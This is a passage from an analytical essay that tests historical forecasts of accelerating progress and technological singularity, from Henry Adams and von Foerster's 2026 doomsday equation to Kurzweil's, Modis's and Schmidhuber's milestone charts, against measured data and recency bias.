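Thought did not reach its limit in 1921. Physicists were then giving up the ether, the supposed medium for light after which Adams named his last phase, because Einstein's theory of relativity made it unnecessary. Adams had sensed a revolution coming in physics, and it was under way by then, with quantum mechanics following within a few years. But it led to a great deal of further research, not to the end of thought. Research was also continuing in 2025, and no Ethereal Phase had begun or ended.

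Adams could not have calculated a reliable date this way in any case, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. He used years, and the same rule applied to the same 300 years in other units would give quite different answers.

| Unit | Electric Phase ends | Ethereal Phase ends |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 1905 | 1905 |
| Years | 1917 | 1921 |
| Decades | 1955 | 1978 |
| Centuries | 2073 | 2205 |

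Measuring the history of thought in years rather than decades is an arbitrary choice. A doubling time avoids this problem, because ten years and 120 months are the same length of time.

The rule also doesn't lead to a singularity, because repeated square roots shrink towards 1 rather than towards zero, as the doubling times of a hyperbola do. After the Ethereal Phase, the next phases would last about 2 years, 1.4 years, 1.2 years and so on, each longer than a year, so the series could continue forever. Adams ended it in 1921 only because he could not think of any more phases.

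Adams's rule can also be tested by running it backwards, which he did not do. He placed a phase of animal instinct before the Religious Phase and supposed that it had lasted for millions of years. By his rule, it should have lasted 90,000 × 90,000 years, or 8.1 billion, which is longer than the Earth has existed (about 4.5 billion years).

Adams had a single data point, the 300 years of the Mechanical Phase, and he had chosen both ends of it himself. 2025 looks more striking now than in 1909 because it fell during an AI boom, but the date depends on his suggestion that the Mechanical Phase might last until 2000. He suggested just as seriously that the phase had ended in about 1870, when the dynamo came into use. By the same rule, thought would then have reached its limit in 1890, nineteen years before he wrote the essay.

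## Forecasts from counts of people, papers and inventions, 1920 to 1975

Henry Adams guessed how many minds were pursuing new forces, but he never counted them. In the half-century after his death in 1918, others counted inventions first, then scientific journals, scientists and the world's population. These counts allowed them to make forecasts precise enough to be proved wrong, the most famous of which was for a specific day in November 2026.

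### Ogburn's argument from combination

The American sociologist William Ogburn argued in *Social Change* (1922) that people make new inventions by combining older ones. Nobody could have invented the streetcar during the last ice age, however clever they were, because the parts did not exist. A larger stock of inventions therefore yields more new ones, which enlarge the stock again.

In the same year Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including the calculus and the telephone. They took this as a sign that once the ingredients are available, somebody will soon put them together. The list is decent evidence that the existing stock matters. But it can't show how much the yearly number of inventions rises when the stock doubles, and the case for acceleration depends on that.

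Ten inventions can be combined into 45 pairs and twenty into 190, so doubling the stock of inventions roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs. If a fixed share of all pairs led to new inventions each year, the stock would grow hyperbolically and reach infinity on a definite date.

However, somebody has to test each pair. A fixed number of inventors, each able to test ten pairs a year, would produce about the same number of inventions every year no matter how many pairs remained untested. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 1998 that the ultimate limit on growth may be people's capacity to work through new ideas rather than the supply of them.

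### When combination leads to a singularity

Old inventions also fall out of use. Few engineers now build anything from the parts of a mail coach. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, worked out how this ageing affects growth. They credit the idea of combination to the economist Brian Arthur, who wrote long after Ogburn. In slightly simplified notation, their argument is:

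1. An invention becomes less useful as an ingredient as newer ones appear. Suppose its usefulness falls in proportion to 1/ageᵍ, where its age is the number of inventions made since and g is between 0 and 1. The usable stock then grows as N¹⁻ᵍ instead of N.
2. Each new invention needs m ingredients. The number of new inventions per year is therefore proportional to the usable stock multiplied by itself m times.
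3. This gives dN/dt = cNʳ, where c is a constant and r = m(1 − g). As before, a singularity requires r to be above 1, so m must be greater than 1/(1 − g).

If every invention combines two earlier ones, the results are as follows.

| How old inventions lose their usefulness | r | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (g = 0) | 2 | Hyperbolic, with a singularity |
| Slowly (g = 0.25) | 1.5 | Faster than exponential, with a singularity |
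| Faster (g = 0.5) | 1 | Exponential |
| Faster still (g = 0.75) | 0.5 | Slower than exponential |
| Exponentially | 2 at first, later 0 | Hyperbolic at first, later linear |

The last row shows the most troubling case for a forecaster. When usefulness decays exponentially, the number of usable inventions has a ceiling, about half a million in one of the paper's examples. While the total is far below the ceiling, nearly all inventions are usable and growth looks hyperbolic. Later, old inventions drop out as fast as new ones arrive, and the number of new inventions per year becomes constant. Anyone who fitted a hyperbola to the early phase would wrongly predict a singularity.

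Solé and colleagues also fitted the simple model without ageing to American patents, and it gave a singularity in 2027. They used only the years from 1980 to 2010 because the longer record did not follow a single rule. Patents grew roughly exponentially during the Industrial Revolution, then more slowly than exponentially for most of the following period. Solé and colleagues warned that choosing which years to fit was "far from simple", and that patent office policy had affected the numbers.

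The fit implies that the total number of patents would grow almost fivefold between the end of 2010 and June 2024, when the office issued patent number 12 million, but the total grew by about half.

Heylighen argues in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* that more efficient technology frees time and energy for research, which speeds up innovation further. He extrapolates a hyperbolic model of this feedback and gets a singularity around 2040.

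### Price's journals and scientists

Derek de Solla Price, a British physicist who became a historian of science, began studying the growth of science while teaching in Singapore around 1950. He was looking after a set of the *Philosophical Transactions* of the Royal Society, and when he stacked the volumes by decade, the height of the piles rose exponentially.

He went on to count scientific journals of all kinds in *Science Since Babylon* (1961) and *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). His count rose from about 10 in 1750 to about 100 in 1800, 1,000 in 1850 and 10,000 in 1900. That is growth of 4.7% a year, or a doubling every 15 years. The count included journals that had closed, so it could never fall.

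Price's best-known figure is that 80 to 90% of all the scientists who had ever lived were alive when he wrote. This follows from the doubling time and doesn't show that the age was extraordinary. If the number of scientists doubles every 15 years, and a scientist lives for another 45 years after starting work, the number doubles three times during those 45 years, and seven-eighths of all the scientists who have ever lived are still alive. Price pointed out that the same had been true for most of the history of modern science. Campanella's boast about his hundred years could stay true for centuries for the same reason.

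Price's data therefore show rapid growth at a steady rate, which is not accelerating progress in the strict sense. He also saw that this growth had to end, because the number of scientists was growing much faster than the population. Another hundredfold increase, he wrote, would mean two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog. At his doubling time, that increase would take a century.

He concluded that science must follow an S-curve, or logistic curve, which looks exponential at first, then levels off at a ceiling. He thought science had passed the midpoint of its curve in the 1940s or 1950s. He allowed that a new curve might begin where an old one flattened, as had happened when each new design of particle accelerator took over as the previous one neared its limit.

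Price was right that scientists can't outnumber people, but he seems to have expected the growth of science to slow too early. Lutz Bornmann and colleagues estimated in 2021 that scientific publications had grown by about 4% a year over the long run, doubling every 17 years, with no sign of levelling off. American spending on research stopped rising as a share of national income in the mid-1960s, soon after Price wrote, but that share has since passed its old peak.

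Forecasters had already struggled to predict where population growth would stop. In 1920 the biologist Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed fitted an S-curve to the American census and estimated a ceiling of about 197 million people, which the country passed in the 1960s. According to *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem*, Pearl and others also predicted a succession of ceilings for the whole world, and the population passed each one without levelling off. Until a curve starts to bend, the data reveal very little about where the ceiling is.

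### Von Foerster's equation

In *Science* on 4 November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a population forecast that set no upper limit. Von Foerster was an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois.

Von Foerster and colleagues accepted that a fruit fly population in a milk bottle grows along an S-curve, because the flies compete for food and space. But people can communicate and form coalitions against nature, so a larger population might be better at surviving. In that case the growth rate would rise with the number of people. Ogburn made a similar argument about inventions.

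To test the idea, they gathered population estimates from encyclopaedias, almanacs, a League of Nations yearbook and the work of demographers, and threw out any that seemed to copy another. They chose the constants that brought the curve closest to the 24 estimates that were left, and got

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)⁰·⁹⁹

where t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the simple hyperbola. The typical gap between the curve and an estimate was about 7%.

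Seven per cent is impressive for two thousand years of data, but many of the early estimates were guesses. For 1700 the formula gives about 580 million people, close to the modern estimate of about 600 million. For AD 1 it gives 95 million, but most modern estimates are between 170 and 300 million.

Extended further back, the formula gives a population of one person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The paper points this out as a joke. It also calculates that, with the equation and the figures, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

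They were more serious about food. Technology had kept people fed for over a hundred generations, through several technological revolutions, so they were confident it would do so for at least three more. They concluded that their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

### The date and the critics

The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November 2026, as IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* points out, and von Foerster's birthday was 13 November. "It was a joke," the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. Perhaps the calculation landed on his birthday by luck, or perhaps the three chose the second decimal place to match it, as the wide margin of error allowed them to do.

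Von Foerster wanted to draw attention to birth control. The paper proposed a "peoplo-stat" to hold the population steady, which would mean cutting the birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family. He had in mind methods such as heavy taxes on larger families.

*Science* printed letters from mathematicians and demographers who called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), adapted from The Conversation. The three vigorously defended their mathematics in reply. People who wanted a frightening number also used the equation. In 1963 a witness from the chemical industry cited it to a Canadian parliamentary committee as a reason to use pesticides, and in 1971 it came up in an abortion case before the US Supreme Court.

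One objection was that no population can double in less than nine months. This is true but weak, because the formula does not require such a short doubling time until 2025. (The paper prints the doubling time as 0.445 of the time left before the infinite date, but its own equation gives 0.503.)

The Hutterites, a religious community in North America, provide a stricter test. In the middle of the twentieth century, their very large families made their numbers grow by about 4% a year, close to the highest rate ever recorded from births alone. The formula requires the whole world's population to grow faster than that from soon after 2000. So a critic in 1960 could have shown that the population would depart from the curve within about 45 years, but not when in that period it would start to do so.

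### The formula against the counts

The table compares the formula's population in the middle of each year with United Nations estimates, in billions.

| Year | Formula | Estimate | Error of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7% too low |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 11% too low |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4% too low |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 14% too high |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 60% too high |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 3.6 times too high |

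For more than thirty years, the doomsday equation erred mainly by predicting too few people. According to SciTechDaily, it did better than most demographers throughout the 1970s and 1980s. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two articles in *Science* from this period: James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). Umpleby was right, since the population in 1987 was about 7% above the equation's prediction.

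The population count fell below the formula's figure in about 1993. The two were so close at that time that a small revision to either could change which was higher, which helps to explain why people have dated the formula's failure so differently. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* describes the population as still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the date.

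When the predicted date arrived, on 13 November 2026, about 8.3 billion people were alive and the population was growing by less than 1% a year. The paper's margin of error runs until 2032, but its formula had already been badly wrong for two decades, so the extra years can't make the forecast right.

### Falling birth rates

The world's population growth rate peaked at about 2.3% in 1963, three years after the paper appeared. That year was unusually high, partly because births in China rebounded after the famine of 1959–61, but growth stayed near 2% for the rest of the decade and then declined. IBTimes UK attributes the fall in fertility to easier access to contraception, more education and paid work for women, the growth of cities and changes in what families wanted. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level.

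Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children. That is a fair criticism of the equation, but less so of the paper, which called for exactly that and specified by how much. The paper forecast only what would happen if growth continued as it had for two thousand years. But the birth rate fell without a world "peoplo-stat". Some governments pushed hard for smaller families, most notoriously China's, but in many countries couples had fewer children without being forced to.

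The population kept growing when the birth rate halved, because people lived longer and the large generations born earlier were having children. The United Nations expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

Cohen's 1995 model connects the S-curve with the hyperbola. Yakovenko describes it as a pair of "Malthus-Condorcet" equations. Each extra person uses some of what the earth can supply but also helps to increase the supply. Growth is faster than exponential if each extra person raises the number of people the earth can support by more than one, and follows an S-curve if the increase is less than one. The model is a neat way to put the dispute between Malthus and Condorcet into numbers, but a limit on what the earth can support is a poor explanation for the slowdown after 1963, because food production was keeping up with the population.

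### Yakovenko's revised curve

Yakovenko's reanalysis keeps the hyperbola only from about 1700 to 2000. He finds roughly exponential growth from 10,000 to 3000 BC, then a long period in which the growth rate rose slowly. Around 1693, where his two later curves cross, the number of people added each year roughly quadrupled. If the older, slower curve had continued, there would now be about 0.8 billion people. *Global population*, which studies population up to 2023, also finds that the pattern of growth changed several times, including around the fall of the Roman Empire. On this evidence, von Foerster's single curve was probably wrong even as a description of the previous two thousand years.

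Extrapolated, Yakovenko's hyperbola reaches infinity in 2030. To stop it from doing so, he borrowed a technique from quantum physics. Instead of dividing a constant by the years left, 2030 − t, he divides it by

√((2030 − t)² + 32²)

The square root is almost the same as the number of years left when 2030 is far off, but it never falls below 32. The population therefore peaks in 2030, at 8.23 billion. He argues that growth had to slow at about this point because the time it takes a population to multiply can't shrink far below a human lifetime.

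The new curve fits the data from 1700 to 2023 well, but the predicted peak already looks too low. The World Bank figures he used reached 8.06 billion in 2023 and have been rising by about 70 million a year. At that rate, they would pass 8.23 billion by early 2026.

His forecast for the years after the peak is harder to believe. Because the formula is symmetrical, it makes the population fall as quickly as it rose, to 5.82 billion in 2062, a loss of more than 1% a year for three decades. The United Nations, which tracks births and deaths by age group, expects about 10 billion people at that date. Yakovenko replies that the UN has been lowering its forecasts, and that a delay of a decade or two would not alter his main findings. The peak could come earlier than the UN forecasts, but his formula contains no information about how many children people will have, so there is little reason to expect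 the decline to mirror the rise.

### Where a warning could have come from

Between 1700 and 2000 the population grew about tenfold and stayed close to a hyperbola for nearly all of that time. This long, accurate fit did not show that growth was about to slow, or even settle the date of the supposed singularity. Johansen and Sornette fitted curves to the population data up to 2000, trying 2030, 2040 and 2050 as the date when the population would become infinite, and Yakovenko finds that all three allow a decent fit. In his model, only the data from after 2000, when the population was already falling below the hyperbola, rule out the later dates.

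The population's growth rate began to fall in the 1960s. In the mid-1970s it dropped below the rate the formula required, almost twenty years before the total population fell below the formula's curve. When Umpleby reported in 1987 that the population was still above the curve, its growth rate had been falling for two decades.

Even so, someone watching the population growth rate in 1970 could not have known that its decline would last, because the rate had fallen before, during wars and famines, and recovered each time. To judge whether this decline was different, a forecaster had to find out why couples were having fewer children, which a curve fitted to total population could not show.

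## Milestone charts, and whether memory makes history seem to speed up

Von Foerster based his curve on estimates of world population, which can be counted, but later forecasts of a singularity have often relied on lists of milestones that somebody has to choose. Recency bias can lead people listing milestones from memory to include more recent ones, making history seem to speed up even if it did not.

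### Vinge's thirty years

Vernor Vinge argued for a coming singularity without a list of milestones. In a short 1983 article for the magazine *Omni*, he wrote that people would soon create minds greater than their own, and that history would then reach a kind of singularity, as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. Ten years later, he gave dates for this in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993).

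Computer hardware had improved along a remarkably steady curve for decades. Largely because of this trend, Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, whether it came from computers, networks, closer links between people and machines, or biology. Such minds would speed up progress, including progress in building still better minds. A critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for the previous thirty years, so Vinge gave a range of dates, saying he would be "surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030".

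Apart from the hardware trend, he used the past mainly for an analogy. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, but people can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected minds greater than ours to bring another jump of this kind, so his forecast doesn't depend on milestone charts. He also said it might fail if brains turned out to be far more powerful than most researchers thought. Engineers would then be unable to automate the increasingly complex design work, and hardware curves would start to level off in the early 2000s.

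Vinge had the impression that progress was accelerating. When he began writing, he could easily come up with ideas that took decades to spread, but by 1993 they seemed to take more like eighteen months. He added that he might just be losing his imagination as he got old.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil made the long run of history central to the argument. The theory that Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, set out has four parts:

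1. Each stage of evolution, biological or technological, supplies the tools for the next. Engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper, as he wrote on the website Edge, and now they use computers to design computers.
2. Progress therefore gets faster.
3. Success attracts money. As computing becomes cheaper and more useful, people spend more on improving it, which speeds it up again.
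4. Any single method follows an S-curve and eventually runs out. A new method then takes over, so the overall growth continues.

His best example of the last point is computing, where relays replaced electromechanical calculators and were followed by vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected engineers to run out of ways to shrink transistors by 2019 and to build circuits in three dimensions instead.

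Price had also thought a new curve might begin where an old one flattened, but he did not assume one always would. Travel, for example, became much faster when trains replaced coaches and again when aeroplanes replaced trains, but airliners today fly at about the same speed as the jets of 1960. Kurzweil's theory does not explain why a new method must arrive when an old one reaches its limit.

His mathematical model is simple. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers. The computing power that a dollar buys is proportional to W, and more computing power produces more knowledge, so

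dW/dt = kW

This is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then lets total spending on computers grow exponentially too, at a rate g:

dW/dt = keᵍᵗW

Now the percentage growth rate, keᵍᵗ, itself grows exponentially. This is the doubly exponential growth that he thought long-run data showed. (The solution in his essay has t² in the exponent, which grows more slowly, but the faster curve is the correct solution to his equations.)

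All the strict acceleration in this model comes from rising spending on computers. That spending can outgrow the economy only until it takes up most of the economy. After that, the growth rate of computing can rise no faster than the economy does.

Kurzweil also claimed that the rate of "paradigm shifts", or fundamental changes of method, was doubling every decade. He concluded that progress in the twenty-first century would equal about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is nearer 15,000 years. He seems to have counted each decade at the speed reached at its end. But if the yearly amount of progress doubles every ten years, the accumulated total soon does too, so even 20,000 years of progress would require only steady exponential growth.

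*Appendix L*, on the website of the historian Michael Bess, seems to reduce Kurzweil's forecast to absurdity. If each cycle of progress takes half as long as the one before, then within about 27 years all the technological change of the twentieth century would fit into eight hours. Kurzweil invited this reading by writing that the world would make twenty years of progress in fourteen years and then do the same again in seven. But if the rate of progress doubles every decade, as his rule says, successive blocks of twenty years' progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and the fifteenth still takes almost a year. The objection works against a forecast that the intervals will keep halving, but Kurzweil's rule doesn't imply that.

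### Where 2045 comes from

Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, comes from the price of computing. He estimated in 2005 that a human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations a second, so ten billion brains perform 10²⁶. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by the mid-2040s. If the world then spent a trillion dollars a year on computers, it would annually add a billion times the computing power of all human brains.

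In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) accepts that growth rates will stay finite and that the curve has no break in it. He calls the change a singularity because he thinks it is large enough to deserve the name, so the choice of 2045 over 2035 or 2055 is a judgement about how much computing is enough. His 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps 2045, as well as 2029 for AI that matches human beings. It also keeps the law of accelerating returns, though mainly for information technologies, where he can track it through prices.

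### The chart of milestones

The 2005 book's best-known picture is a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". To make such a chart, a person lists important events, then plots how long ago each one happened on the horizontal axis and the time until the next event on the vertical axis. Both axes are logarithmic, with each division ten times the one before, so four billion years and fourteen years fit on the same page.

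Kurzweil's points run from the origin of life, two billion years before complex cells, to the personal computer, fourteen years before the World Wide Web. They lie close to a straight line. To show that he had not just picked events that fit, he plotted fifteen lists together, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, and got a thicker line with the same slope.

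The fifteen lists are less independent than their number suggests. Two are by the same person, the physicist Theodore Modis, and several others come from specialists in human origins, who naturally included more detail as they approached modern humans. More importantly, everyone who compiled a list was looking back from roughly the same date.

### Why the points fall on a line

Here is a list of eight events with invented dates. The dates have no pattern except that more of them are recent. The last event happened 10 years ago.

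| Years before present | Years to the next event | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 40% |
| 6,000 | 3,500 | 58% |
| 2,500 | 2,000 | 80% |
| 500 | 300 | 60% |
| 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 30 | 20 | 67% |

The shares in the last column vary irregularly, but the points fall almost exactly on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, with a correlation of 0.995.

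The charts' logarithmic scales produce most of the apparent straight line. If an event happened 500 years ago, the gap before the next one on the list can't be longer than 500 years, so no point can lie above the diagonal. Doubling a gap from 40% to 80% of an event's age moves the point by less than a third of a division, where each division is a factor of ten. Kurzweil's chart is almost ten divisions wide, so differences of that size hardly show.

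If events were evenly spaced, say one every thousand years, all the gaps would be equal and the line would be flat. The slope therefore shows that the listed events get sparser further back in time. Either real acceleration or the forgetting of older events would produce this pattern.

Another problem is that if each gap between milestones is a fixed share of the time before the present, the gaps shrink to zero at whatever date the chart's maker chose as the present. Someone who drew such a chart in 1900 from events that seemed important then could have found history converging on 1900.

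If milestones were converging on 2045, a chart drawn in 2005 should show longer recent gaps than if they were converging on 2005. Suppose each gap is half the time left before the convergence. Kurzweil's chart places the personal computer in about 1976, 69 years before 2045, so the next milestone should have come about 35 years later. If the milestones were converging on 2005, it should have come about 15 years later. The gap on the chart is 14 years. One pair of events proves little, but this one fits convergence on 2005, the year the chart was published, better than convergence on 2045.

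### How Modis pooled the lists

Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, tried to make the choice of milestones more objective. He collected 302 dates from thirteen lists and sorted them into time periods that got longer the further back they went. He declared a "canonical" milestone wherever dates bunched together and ended up with 28, from the Big Bang to the internet.

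Pooling lists reduces the influence of any one author's taste, but it can't remove a bias that all the authors share. The method also adds a bias, because Modis chose the length of each period so that it would contain one cluster. If the periods lengthen by a constant factor and each produces one milestone, the gaps between milestones will lengthen by roughly the same factor. The milestones for the twentieth century, on which any forecast depends most, came almost entirely from two lists, Modis's own and that of the astronomer Carl Sagan.

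He then assumed that all 28 milestones were equally important, and defined importance as the complexity a milestone added multiplied by the time until the next one. In symbols, where I is the same for every milestone,

ΔC = I/ΔT

Modis inferred complexity from the gaps between milestones, counting a shorter gap as greater complexity. He did not measure complexity separately, so his curves of it contain no information beyond the milestones' dates.

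Modis fitted two curves to these values, using the milestone's number in place of the year. On the exponential curve, complexity multiplies by about 2.1 at each milestone, so each gap is a little under half the one before. In calendar time this is hyperbolic growth, because the gaps add up to a finite period. On the logistic curve, complexity rises, peaks and falls, so milestones bunch together and then spread out again. He preferred the logistic curve because it fitted somewhat better and was more consistent with common sense. His later update shows that the two fits differ noticeably only at the most recent point.

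Forecasts from these 28 milestones differ widely. The table combines forecasts from *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) and *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024).

| Method | Next milestones | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Modis, exponential | 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020, 2021 | Gaps shrink to nothing soon afterwards |
| Modis, logistic | 2033, 2078, 2146, 2270, 2515 | Milestones keep thinning out |
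| *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, smooth curve | Not given | Singularity in 2057, with a large margin of error |
| *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, step by step | 2045, 2065 | No singularity |

### Modis's thinning milestones

Modis looked for the five milestones that the exponential curve had predicted would occur by 2021, found none, and took this as support for the logistic curve. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counts the AI systems of 2023 as a milestone equal to the internet, which arrived ten years earlier than he had forecast. He now expects the next milestone around 2050 to 2052, followed by others at growing intervals.

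For this paper he dropped everything before the domestication of fire and assembled 128 dates. ChatGPT supplied 25 milestones, which he checked and edited. The last six canonical milestones fall in about 1458, 1769, 1896, 1951, 1995 and 2023, so the gaps between them are 311, 127, 55, 44 and 28 years. The gaps have been shrinking less steeply since the middle of the twentieth century, which is why a curve with a peak fits them. But milestones become less frequent only in the forecast, and no gap in the list is yet longer than the one before it.

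Modis's theoretical reason for expecting the peak is an analogy with cream stirred into coffee. The cup is simple when the cream sits on top, complicated while it swirls, and simple again once everything has mixed. But a cup of coffee is a nearly closed system that moves toward equilibrium. Human society receives energy from outside, and Modis himself describes the evolution of the world as an open system. The analogy doesn't date the peak and gives little reason to think one must come soon.

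Older milestones on his list are also much broader than recent ones. One combines the wheel, writing, bronze, the pyramid at Giza, Hammurabi's laws and the Olmecs, which span more than two thousand years. The internet and AI are separate milestones 28 years apart. A historian in the year 4000 might well combine them with the transistor into one milestone called the invention of computing.

Modis himself has asked whether there might be no acceleration at all, in a chapter published in a 2012 book on the singularity despite the "vehement objections" of the book's editor. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on his list beside the internet, and he wondered whether anyone would have heard of either in a thousand years.

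He has since given two replies. The first, that the very greatest milestones should not be forgotten over time, is reasonable. The second is that his forecasts depend mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, too short a period for anyone to have forgotten something of the greatest importance. This addresses forgetting but not the lumping of many events into one milestone. His milestone for about 1896 alone covers electricity, radio, the telephone, television, cars, aeroplanes, Einstein and the First World War.

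### Schmidhuber and the historian of 1525

The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose research helped to make modern neural networks possible, produced a neater series than Kurzweil's and then explained why readers should distrust it. In 2006, Schmidhuber, in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, took 2040 as the end point and counted backwards in lifetimes of 80 years, doubling the distance each time. The series begins 512 lifetimes back, when modern humans spread from Africa. Its later steps are:

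| Lifetimes before 2040 | Date | Some of the events he placed there |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3080 BC | First high civilisations, writing |
| 32 | 520 BC | Greek democracy and science |
| 16 | 760 | Printing in China, spread of Islamic culture |
| 8 | 1400 | Mongol Empire, European printing, Reformation |
| 4 | 1720 | Enlightenment, first steam engines |
| 2 | 1880 | Cheap electricity, germ theory |
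| 1 | 1960 | Commercial computers, spacecraft, structure of DNA |
| ½ | 2000 | Personal computers and the Web |
| ¼ | 2020 | Still in the future when he wrote |

Schmidhuber allowed each date an error of not much more than 10% of its distance from 2040. For the step at 1400, that gives a range of roughly 1336 to 1464. Two of his own examples fall outside even this generous range. The Reformation began in 1517, and the Mongol Empire had started to break up before 1300.

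The step predicted for 2020 fared better, because OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 that year and a believer could fairly count it. But someone compiling a list of milestones can nearly always find an event for a given date, and could have used the COVID-19 pandemic if GPT-3 had not been released.

He pointed out that he was born in 1963 and could not expect to live long past 2040, which might tempt him to find patterns that ended in time for him to see the result. Kurzweil's lists did not reassure him, since their authors were all modern and probably shared the same bias. He then imagined a historian in 1525 who regarded three recent events as the great breakthroughs:

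1. Printing reaches Europe in about 1444.
2. Columbus reaches America 48 years later, in 1492.
3. The Reformation begins another 24 years later, in about 1516.

The second gap is half the first. If gaps keep halving, the next events should come after 12 years, then 6, then 3, in 1528, 1534 and 1537. The whole series adds up to

48 + 24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + … = 96

so history converges in 1444 + 96 = 1540.

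Schmidhuber's historian has good company in Luther, though Luther expected the end without doing any arithmetic.

The sum also depends heavily on the dates chosen. Gutenberg printed his Bible in about 1454 and Luther published his theses in 1517. With those dates the gaps are 38 and 25 years, so each is about two-thirds of the one before. A ten-year disagreement about when printing began therefore moves the convergence by 25 years, from 1540 to 1565.

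### Equal space for longer and longer periods

Schmidhuber suggested a general rule behind such patterns. Both people and societies may give the same amount of memory to periods that get exponentially longer the further back they go. For example, the time between two and four lifetimes ago would get about as much memory as the time between four and eight.

Suppose people have always made exactly one great invention every ten years. A historian writes a short book with one invention from the period 10 to 20 years ago, one from 20 to 40, one from 40 to 80, and so on. The book includes the only invention from the most recent period, but leaves out about 63 of those made 640 to 1,280 years ago. If each entry comes from the recent end of its period, the inventions in the book are 10, 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640 years old. Going forward in time, each gap between them is half the one before, so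 history seems to converge on the present. If the historian used the same method for a new edition a century later, the apparent date of convergence would also move forward by a century.

Schmidhuber offered this as a conjecture, without evidence, but psychologists have found something similar in individuals. In 1974 Herbert Crovitz and Harold Schiffman asked students to recall a personal memory for each word on a list and to say how old the memory was. The number of memories per day of past life fell roughly as a power of their age. If it fell exactly in inverse proportion to age, then going back in time, periods that were each twice as long as the one before would hold the same number of memories, which is Schmidhuber's rule. Older adults don't fit this rule, however, because they remember unusually many events from when they were between about ten and thirty.

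Collective memory is less regular, because people also remember founders and heroes from long ago. When Henry Roediger and Andrew DeSoto asked Americans to name as many presidents as they could, people recalled the most recent ones well, as the rule predicts, but also the first few and Abraham Lincoln.

Books also show strong forgetting. Jean-Baptiste Michel and colleagues counted how often individual years were mentioned in millions of digitised books. Mentions of "1880" took 32 years to fall to half their peak, while mentions of "1973" took only ten. This supports recency bias, but not a single fixed rule for it, because forgetting seems to have become faster.

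Old lists of inventions allow a more direct test. *Nova Reperta*, a series of prints from the end of the sixteenth century, celebrated nineteen discoveries. Modis's table of human milestones includes four of them: America, the compass, gunpowder and printing. It omits the other fifteen, including the mechanical clock, eyeglasses and the windmill. The table also omits all four impossibilities that Henry Adams saw become real as a child, among them the railway and the telegraph, and it has no milestones between 1769 and 1896.

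Things that seemed epoch-making at the time do drop out, within little more than a century. But the comparison also gives Modis's first reply some support. The four survivors from *Nova Reperta* include printing, the compass and gunpowder, the same three inventions that Cardano and Bacon singled out. The top of the list has been stable for four hundred years, but a list of 28 milestones must also include lower-ranked items, which have not been stable.

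### Series that do not depend on memory

This bias makes the historian's list poor evidence for or against acceleration. The book would look the same in the imaginary world of one invention per decade as it would if inventions really were speeding up.

Measured series, such as the number of passengers a railway carried, largely avoid the problem because they don't depend on what people remember. They show that acceleration has sometimes been real, as it was for world population until the 1960s and for British output per head during the Industrial Revolution. Estimates for early periods, such as the population in 1300, are rough, but demographers have no particular reason to make them fit a curve.

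Kurzweil also has a measured series, which is much better evidence than his milestones. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. Because the doubling time fell, this is accelerating progress in the strict sense.

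The acceleration did not continue as he expected. His essay forecast that by about 2023, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, which he then estimated to be the capacity of one human brain. In late 2022 a leading graphics card cost $1,600, or roughly $1,000 in 2001 dollars. It performed about 8 × 10¹³ standard calculations a second, or 7 × 10¹⁴ of the less precise kind that neural networks can use. Even the second figure is only about a thirtieth of his forecast. At the pace he predicted, the hardware was about five years behind schedule. That is a modest error for a forecast made two decades ahead, but it means the doubling time had stopped shrinking.

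Measuring a series does not remove the bias in choosing which one to measure. Kurzweil, who had worked with computers since he was a boy, chose computing much as Adams had chosen coal.

### How much a report of acceleration is worth

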